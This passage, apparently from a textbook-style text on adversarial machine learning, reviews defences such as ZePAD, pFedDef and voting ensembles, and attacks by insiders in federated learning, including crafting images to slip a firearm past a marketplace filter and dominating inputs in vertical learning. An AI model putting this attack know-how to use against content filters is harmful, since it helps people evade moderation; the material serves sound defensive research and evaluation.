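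The ZePAD paper's appendix includes a stronger baseline, which appears to combine two public encoders. ZePAD's average benign accuracy was 1.9 points lower than this baseline's on CIFAR-10, 0.6 lower on STL-10 and 0.5 lower on the ImageNet categories. The name "zero-sacrifice" is therefore slightly too strong, although ZePAD's robust accuracy was far higher than the baseline's on all six datasets.

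### What the white-box tests cover

In the main tests, the attacker knows the pre-training method and data of one public encoder. In the appendix's white-box tests, the attacker has both public encoders but not the local one. A true white-box attacker would also have the local encoder, the heads and the voting rule.

Average robust accuracy in these tests ranged from 52.35% on the ImageNet categories to 89.10% on house numbers. Some results suggest that the attack made poor use of its extra information. One version of ZePAD, built from one encoder pre-trained with BYOL and one with another method, W-MSE, appears in both sets of tests. On house numbers, its robust accuracy was 75.65% when the attacker knew only the W-MSE encoder and 85.68% when the attacker knew both. An attacker who knows both encoders could still use the attack on the W-MSE encoder alone, so 85.68% cannot be the worst case.

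Lei and colleagues also tested four other universal attacks. ZePAD's robust accuracy against these was 72% to 78% in one comparison, so its protection is not limited to AdvEncoder. But they report no attack that targets all three branches and the voting rule together. Someone with full knowledge of ZePAD could easily build one, because the weighted vote is a smooth function of the picture and PGD could follow its gradient.

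The local branch is an obvious target because it has had no adversarial training. If an attack makes it completely certain of a wrong answer, its vote has strength 4.48. Two other branches that are each 90% confident in the right answer would still outvote it, but only by 51% to 49%. If their confidence fell to 80%, the wrong answer would win. An attacker without the local encoder could train a substitute on similar pictures, as Carlini and Wagner did for detectors in 2017, but the attack might not transfer.

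The training procedure is another reason for doubt. ZePAD's published algorithm generates all the adversarial images before fine-tuning begins and does not update them as the weights change. An encoder can learn to withstand a fixed set of perturbations while remaining vulnerable to new ones, so adversarial training usually generates new examples throughout.

### Detection by comparing confidence

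ZePAD can detect adversarial pictures without additional training. It flags a picture if the adversarially tuned branches are more confident than the local branch by more than 0.1. Of the six datasets, its average detection accuracy was highest on CIFAR-10, at 82.52%. The average was 79.04% on the animal pictures and only 63.91% on house numbers. With one encoder, accuracy on house numbers was 52.38%, little better than guessing if half the test pictures were adversarial.

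ZePAD also gained the most robust accuracy on house numbers, so a vote that improves robustness does not guarantee a good detector. Lei and colleagues do not report a false positive rate or test an attacker who tries to evade the detector. Such an attacker would have to keep the local branch about as confident as the others, and an attack that makes the local branch confident in a wrong answer would already do that.

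### Three encoders or one with a detector

ZePAD takes more compute to prepare and run than a single encoder with a simple detector, but it returns an answer for inputs that a detector would only flag.

| Defence | Encoder runs per picture | Preparation | Response to an attacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder with k-NN distance | 1 | reference pictures and a threshold | a flag |
| One encoder with a response profile | 4 | clean and adversarial pictures, a small classifier | a flag |
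| ZePAD | 3 | two adversarial fine-tunings, a third encoder and three heads | a category, and optionally a flag |

On a powerful desktop graphics card, ZePAD took 0.0714 seconds to process 256 small pictures, compared with 0.0542 for the baseline. Memory use rose from 67 to 157 megabytes. The time rose by only about a third even though ZePAD runs three encoders instead of one. These encoders are small, so fixed overhead such as moving data may have taken up much of the time. With a large encoder, the time could come closer to tripling.

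For the marketplace, the choice also depends on whether moderators can review flagged photographs. If they can, one encoder with a detector is cheaper, and the encoder can stay as it is. ZePAD would suit a service that has to respond immediately, provided that it withstands an attacker who knows its whole design.

### Dividing the work between publisher and user

Lei and colleagues argue that ZePAD needs only one round of adversarial fine-tuning for many tasks, and so takes less computation than tuning for each task once there are more tasks than branches. They tested this by fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and then training heads for other datasets. Robust accuracy on STL-10, which has similar pictures, was 73.19%, about the same as after fine-tuning on STL-10 itself. Robustness carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of picture. Robust accuracy was 59.47% on house numbers and 55.00% on traffic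 signs, compared with 86.97% and 74.93% after fine-tuning on those datasets themselves.

A publisher could spread the cost of adversarial fine-tuning over thousands of users, most of whom could not afford it themselves. But it would have to choose one perturbation budget and one trade-off between robustness and benign accuracy for all of them, including users whom nobody attacks. It could instead release both an ordinary and a robust version of the encoder and let users choose between them.

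The marketplace could start with the robust version, keep it frozen and train only the head. It should then measure robust accuracy on its own prohibited items, and do further adversarial fine-tuning only if the result is too low. If it fine-tunes the whole encoder on clean photographs, it has to measure again, because ordinary training does nothing to preserve the encoder's robustness.

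## Models trained or run jointly by several parties

Organisations can also share a model by training it together or by combining their models' outputs for each input. In federated learning, each party receives a copy of the joint model and could use it to attack the others.

### A round of federated learning

Suppose three marketplaces want a better firearm filter than any of them could train alone, but can't show each other their sellers' photographs. A general marketplace has 8,000 labelled photographs, an electronics site has 1,500 and an antiques site has 500. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe how such a group trains a model:

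1. A central server sends every participant the current global model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each participant sends the server the resulting changes to the weights, but no photographs.
4. The server combines these into a new global model and sends every participant a copy.

The most common way to combine the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each participant by its amount of data:

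w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is participant k's version of the weights, nₖ is its number of training examples and n is the total. If one weight is 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 at the three sites after local training, its new value is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.47. All three sites start the next round from 0.47, and after hundreds of rounds they have the same filter.

Some systems let each participant keep a locally adapted version of the global model, but these versions usually stay close to it. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖wₖ − w‖² to the local training loss to keep a participant's weights wₖ near the global weights w.

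### Attacks from inside the group

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call it an internal evasion attack when someone uses one participant's copy of the model to craft inputs that fool another participant's model. For example, a seller who wants to list a pistol on the general marketplace could bribe an employee of the electronics site for its copy of the filter, run PGD on it, and upload the result. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* that the attacker may also be a former participant who kept its copy.

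Most security research on federated learning concerns participants who send corrupted updates to damage the joint model, rather than adversarial inputs. The server can defend against these participants by limiting the influence of unusual updates. If five participants send values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 40 for one weight, the plain average is 8.4, but a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values first, is 0.53. A 2024 detection-deactivation method for collaborative deep learning also targets participants rather than inputs.

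These defences do not stop the bribed employee, whose site sent only honest updates. The attack happens after training, on a computer that the other participants never see. It also needs only one participant, whereas Xiong and colleagues note that studies of corrupted updates often assume an attacker who controls 10% to 25% of participants.

### Joint, separate and personalised models

Kim and colleagues describe their study as the first to characterise internal evasion attacks. They divided each of several datasets among dozens of simulated participants and compared three ways of training:

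- FedAvg, which gives everyone the same model, so an insider has white-box access to every other participant.
- Separate training, in which each participant uses only its own data.
- FedEM, which trains several shared models and gives each participant a personal mixture of them.

They also ran each method with adversarial training, for which participants made the PGD examples on their own models. The insider used its own model to make adversarial examples. The outsider used a FedAvg model that Kim and colleagues had trained separately. With 40 participants on CIFAR-10, the average results were:

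| Training method | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack by an insider | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Separate | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Separate with adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| FedEM with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Against FedAvg without adversarial training, insiders' and outsiders' attacks both almost always worked, so insiders had hardly any advantage. Adversarial training stopped most of the outsiders' attacks but far fewer of the insiders'. However, the outsiders' substitute model apparently had no adversarial training, and a better substitute might have reduced the difference.

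Kim and colleagues' method, pFedDef, combines personalised models with adversarial training. Their headline result, a relative gain of 60%, is a rise in accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 48% under attack by an insider. Compared with adversarially trained FedAvg, pFedDef lost 14 points of benign accuracy and 15 points of accuracy under attack by outsiders. With these figures, its average accuracy under attack is higher only if insiders carry out more than about 45% of the attacks. The trade-off was better on a set of celebrity faces, where accuracy under attack by an insider rose from 18% to 35% and benign accuracy stayed at 78%.

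The reported accuracy under attack may be too low for personalised and separate models. Kim and colleagues measured benign accuracy on the victim's own pictures, but made the adversarial examples from the attacker's pictures. If the two participants have different kinds of pictures, the victim's model may misclassify some of the attacker's pictures even without a perturbation.

### Why personalised models are harder to fool

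FedEM assumes that every participant's data is a mixture of a few underlying types. The group trains one component model for each type, and participant c combines them:

h_c = Σ π_cm h_m

Here h_m is the component for type m, and π_cm is its share in the participant's mixture. Kim and colleagues used three components. The antiques site might use them in shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, and the electronics site in shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. The server sends all three components to everyone, so an insider has them but doesn't know the other site's shares.

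To measure how much this separates the models, Kim and colleagues compared how far a picture must move in a given direction before each of two models changes its answer. If one changes after a distance of 3 and the other after 5, the gap is 2. The average gap between participants' models rose from 4.48 with FedEM to 32.7 with pFedDef in the directions that attacks use, but only from 6.82 to 8.81 in directions toward ordinary pictures from other categories. Adversarial training therefore made the models disagree mainly about altered pictures.

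The insider can get around the unknown shares by looking for a picture that makes all three components give the highest probability to the same wrong answer. If the participants average the components' probabilities, that answer also ranks highest in every possible mixture. Kim and colleagues tested a related attack by three colluding participants and report that pFedDef withstood it. The attack averaged three perturbations, each computed by one participant on its own model. That average may fool none of the models, so a single perturbation optimised against all the components would be a harder test.

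Participants can also make their models differ more by training them further on their own data after the last joint round. Kim and colleagues found that this made adversarially trained FedAvg about as robust to insider attacks as pFedDef, although too much further training caused overfitting and lowered accuracy on benign inputs. A group that already uses FedAvg could try this first.

### Whether different data protects participants

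When participants' data became more alike, insiders fooled both FedEM and adversarially trained FedAvg more often, while pFedDef became more robust. Xiong and colleagues tried to explain the effect of data mathematically. Their argument starts with two participants who receive the same global model and then train it separately. Let D be the difference between the shares of each category in their data:

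D = Σ |p_A(c) − p_V(c)|

If 10% of the attacker's photographs and 30% of the victim's show prohibited goods, D is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. At each training step, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most b times the previous distance, plus ηDG, where η is the learning rate and G the largest gradient. The distance starts at zero, so after m steps

‖w_A − w_V‖ ≤ ηDG (1 + b + b² + … + bᵐ⁻¹)

If the loss changes by at most ι for each unit of distance between the weights, an adversarial example's loss on the two models differs by at most ι times this bound. So when D is small, an input with a high loss on the attacker's model also has a high loss on the victim's.

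The theorem as printed needs two corrections to give this result. It adds two terms that the proof multiplies, and it leaves out the absolute values in D, without which the differences between category shares always sum to zero. The corrected theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large D does not guarantee that an attack will fail. It also treats photographs within a category as alike. Two sites with the same share of pistols would have D = 0 even if one photographed them in a studio and the other in a dark shop.

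In experiments with CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number images, Xiong and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well between participants whose data differed more. The rank correlations were above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. But this did not usefully protect undefended models, whose accuracy under attack was below 1% in every test, even when participants' data differed greatly.

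Their defence combines federated adversarial training with a filter on the incoming picture. Singular value decomposition writes the picture as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. A mask, which each participant learns during training, then rescales the strengths to weaken patterns that attacks exploit. The table shows the results for one architecture at 8/255, under an iterative attack similar to PGD:

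| Dataset | Participants' data | Adversarial training alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 84.22% | 85.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | different | 49.00% | 53.59% |
| House numbers | similar | 54.13% | 61.55% |
| House numbers | different | 32.90% | 36.30% |

Across all four attacks and both architectures, the filter added about 1 to 9 points. Differences between participants' data had a larger effect. Adversarially trained models were much less robust when the data differed, although the theorem might suggest the opposite. This was probably because the joint training worked less well. On CIFAR-10, benign accuracy also fell, from 93.53% to 86.14%.

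These figures are weak evidence of how the models would hold up against a well-equipped insider. A comparison model that Xiong and colleagues trained on pooled data kept 93.78% accuracy under the same attack, 20 points above RobustBench's top classifier at the same budget. The attack must therefore have been much weaker than a white-box one. Participants receive the latest global model from the server every round, and one who attacked that model might do considerably better.

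### Separate models that vote

The parties can each train their own model rather than share one, and combine only the models' answers. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, divided a dataset among three, five or seven participants, each of which trained its own model. In some tests the participants also used different architectures, optimisers (the rules for updating weights) or learning-rate schedules. For each picture, the system averaged the models' probabilities and chose the category with the highest average.

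They expected this to help because a transferred attack depends on how similar the models' gradients are. For a small step of length ε along the gradient of the attacker's surrogate, the target's loss rises by about

ε ‖g_target‖ cos(g_surrogate, g_target)

where g is the gradient of a model's loss with respect to the picture. A white-box attacker can make the cosine equal to 1. In the extended version of *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024), the average cosine was between 0.02 and 0.03, so a small step had only 2% to 3% of its white-box effect. Real attacks take many steps and can use several surrogates, which makes them stronger than this suggests.

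On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Andreina and colleagues compared these systems with ordinary ensembles, whose models had all trained on the complete dataset:

| System | Number of models | Benign accuracy | Answers that the attacks did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 3 | 88% | 31% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 7 | 94% | 37% |
| Separate data and varied settings | 3 | 85% | 66% |
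| Separate data and varied settings | 7 | 82% | 73% |

Andreina and colleagues call the last column robust accuracy, but their formula also counts wrong answers that stay the same. In one test it was 80% and benign accuracy was 79%, whereas robust accuracy as defined earlier cannot exceed benign accuracy. The seven separate models were still more robust than the ordinary ensemble of seven. With separate models, 18% of the answers were wrong before the attack and the attack changed 27%, so at least 55% were correct and stayed correct. For the ordinary ensemble, that share was at most 37%.

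With seven models, benign accuracy fell by 12 points. Each participant had only a seventh of the data, and adding participants made each share smaller. Every picture also has to go to every participant, which multiplies the computation and shows a seller's photograph to all of them.

Andreina and colleagues attribute most of the gain to participants choosing their own learning rates and similar settings. In their statistical analysis, these choices accounted for 34.5 points, each additional model added 2.9, and differences in architecture made no significant difference. But every system with separately chosen settings also had separate data, and every ordinary ensemble had neither, so the analysis can't separate the two effects. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, separate tuning had no significant effect. On CIFAR-10, making the participants' data more uneven did not significantly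 affect robustness.

### Participants who start from one public encoder

The participants in Andreina and colleagues' study did not share a published encoder. If all seven marketplaces froze the same encoder and trained only their own heads, one perturbation might change most of the votes at once, as in the toy encoder with three heads. Training the heads at different learning rates would do little to prevent this.

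Full fine-tuning on separate data would make the encoders differ, but Zheng and colleagues' attack, which used only the published encoder, still caused an average error rate of 93% on individual fine-tuned models. A vote among several such models might be more robust, since one perturbation would have to fool most of them, but the gain would probably be smaller than with unrelated models. Researchers could test this by repeating Andreina and colleagues' experiment with a common public encoder and an attack on its features.

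They would also have to consider a dishonest participant, who can falsify their own vote as well as craft pictures. If three participants have equal votes and one always reports 100% for "allowed", the other two would need to give "prohibited" an average of more than 75% to stop a pistol.

### When one party's features decide the answer

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same case. For example, a bank might have a customer's income while a financial technology company has her payment history. Without seeing the other's data, each company runs its own part of the model and sends the result to a coordinator, which combines the two results into one credit decision.

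Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, studied what they call adversarial dominating inputs, with which one party controls the joint model's answer almost regardless of what the other contributes. Suppose a company's data produces a score a and a bank's data produces a score b, and the customer gets credit if a + b > 0. If b always lies between −3 and 3, the company can guarantee approval by choosing data that gives a = 4. The attacker wants the same answer for nearly any customer's bank data, whereas an ordinary adversarial example would need to work for only one customer's.

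The attack changes the company's input to lower both the loss for the answer the attacker wants and the influence of the bank's input on the result. It doesn't need the bank's model, because it estimates gradients from the joint answers to a small set of cases (20 in the test with handwritten digits), which the attacker could get by conspiring with a few customers. Reducing the bank's influence can also earn the company a larger reward, because some systems reward each party according to its contribution.

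Pang and colleagues counted an input as dominating if it produced the wanted answer with at least 95% of the other party's test inputs. They limited changes to each feature according to how much it normally varies:

| Data | Unaltered inputs that already dominate | Inputs that the attack made dominating |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 25.0% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle measurements | 0.86% | 87.1% |
| Handwritten digits, split in half | 0.87% | 33.9% |
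| CIFAR-10 pictures, split in half | 2.63% | 91.3% |

They also trained a classifier to tell dominating inputs from normal ones, but its AUROC was only 0.54. Detection may still be possible, because the coordinator receives both parties' results, which this classifier apparently lacked. The coordinator could combine the company's result for one customer with the bank's results for 100 others, and flag the input if the answer stayed the same at least 95 times. This check follows from the definition of a dominating input, so an attacker could not easily avoid it. But the table suggests that it would also flag about a quarter of the unaltered credit records. A strong payment history can legitimately settle a decision, so the coordinator would need another reason to suspect fraud.

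### Detectors without pooled data

The detectors in earlier sections need clean reference pictures, which the three marketplaces cannot put in one place. For Mahalanobis distance, they don't have to. Each site can send the server its number of pictures, the sum of their features and the sum of the products zzᵀ. The server adds these up and calculates

μ = (1/n) Σ z  and  C = (1/n) Σ zzᵀ − μμᵀ

Combining the sums from each site gives exactly the mean and covariance of the pooled data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the totals, can hide each site's sums from the server. A k-NN detector is harder to share because it needs the features of individual pictures.

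Shared statistics can still make a bad detector for a site with unusual pictures. Suppose the general marketplace has 900 clean pictures and the antiques site 100, and the encoder produces one feature. It has a mean of 5 on the general marketplace and 8 on the antiques site, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The pooled mean is 5.3 and the pooled standard deviation 1.35. If the detector flags anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, it accepts values from 2.6 to 8.0. For normally distributed features, the false positive rates are:

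| Site | With shared statistics | With its own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| General marketplace | about 1% | about 5% |
| Antiques site | about 50% | about 5% |
| Both together | about 6% | about 5% |

The shared detector is useless to the antiques site, even though the combined rate looks acceptable. The detector also lets attackers at the general marketplace push the feature up to 8.0 instead of 7.0.

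Each site can instead use the shared statistics for the score and set its own threshold from its own clean pictures. This works poorly for small sites. If the antiques site sets its threshold at the highest score among 100 clean pictures, its expected false positive rate is about 1%, but the true rate has a 5% chance of being above 3%. The site could start with a provisional threshold and correct it as moderators check more pictures.

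An insider would also learn the shared statistics, and could take the detector's score into account when crafting her attack. If each site sets its own threshold, she won't know the other sites' cut-offs, but she can allow for that by keeping the score well below her own site's threshold.

### Results for each participant

Suppose the three marketplaces finish training their filter, and each then adapts its copy. The general marketplace and the electronics site train theirs further on adversarial examples. The antiques site has too few photographs and too little computing power to do the same, so its filter remains almost identical to the joint model. All three use one detector with a shared threshold. A test might give these results:

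| Site | Share of uploads | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy, outsider | Robust accuracy, insider | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General marketplace | 80% | 95% | 80% | 72% | 1% |
| Electronics site | 15% | 93% | 78% | 70% | 2% |
| Antiques site | 5% | 88% | 66% | 12% | 20% |
| Average, weighted by uploads | | 94% | 79% | 69% | 2% |

An insider can defeat the antiques site's filter almost every time, and the detector flags a fifth of the photographs from the site's honest sellers. If a report gave only the last row, the system would look sound. Weighting the sites equally would lower the average under attack by an insider to 51%, which would suggest a problem without showing which site has it. A seller who can list her pistol on any of the three sites will choose the antiques site, so its figure, the lowest of the three, matters most to her.

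Real results can vary just as widely. On a set of news articles, Kim and colleagues' pFedDef had an average accuracy of 52% under attack by an insider, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. An evaluation should therefore report the worst participant's result as well as the average for benign accuracy, robust accuracy and false positives. Testers can report all six pairs of attacker and victim when there are three participants, and when there are 40 participants, and so 1,560 pairs, they can still report the worst result for each victim.

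A test should also give the outsider a realistic starting point. If the joint model was built from a published encoder, the outsider should have that encoder, because a test that gives her only an unrelated model will overstate the system's robustness.

Testers also have to report how the participants' data differed. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that most of the common datasets were not designed for federated learning, so researchers have to divide them artificially. The studies above mostly did this at random with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how unevenly each category or group of pictures is spread among participants. A low value might give one site nearly all the pistols and another nearly all the teapots. This method does not reproduce differences in cameras, lighting or style, which can cause other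 sites' detectors to flag one site's clean photographs. Some datasets keep such differences because they record who produced each example. FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, treats each writer as a participant, and the writers differ in style and in how much data they have. Testing on both kinds of division would show whether a defence depends on how the data is split.
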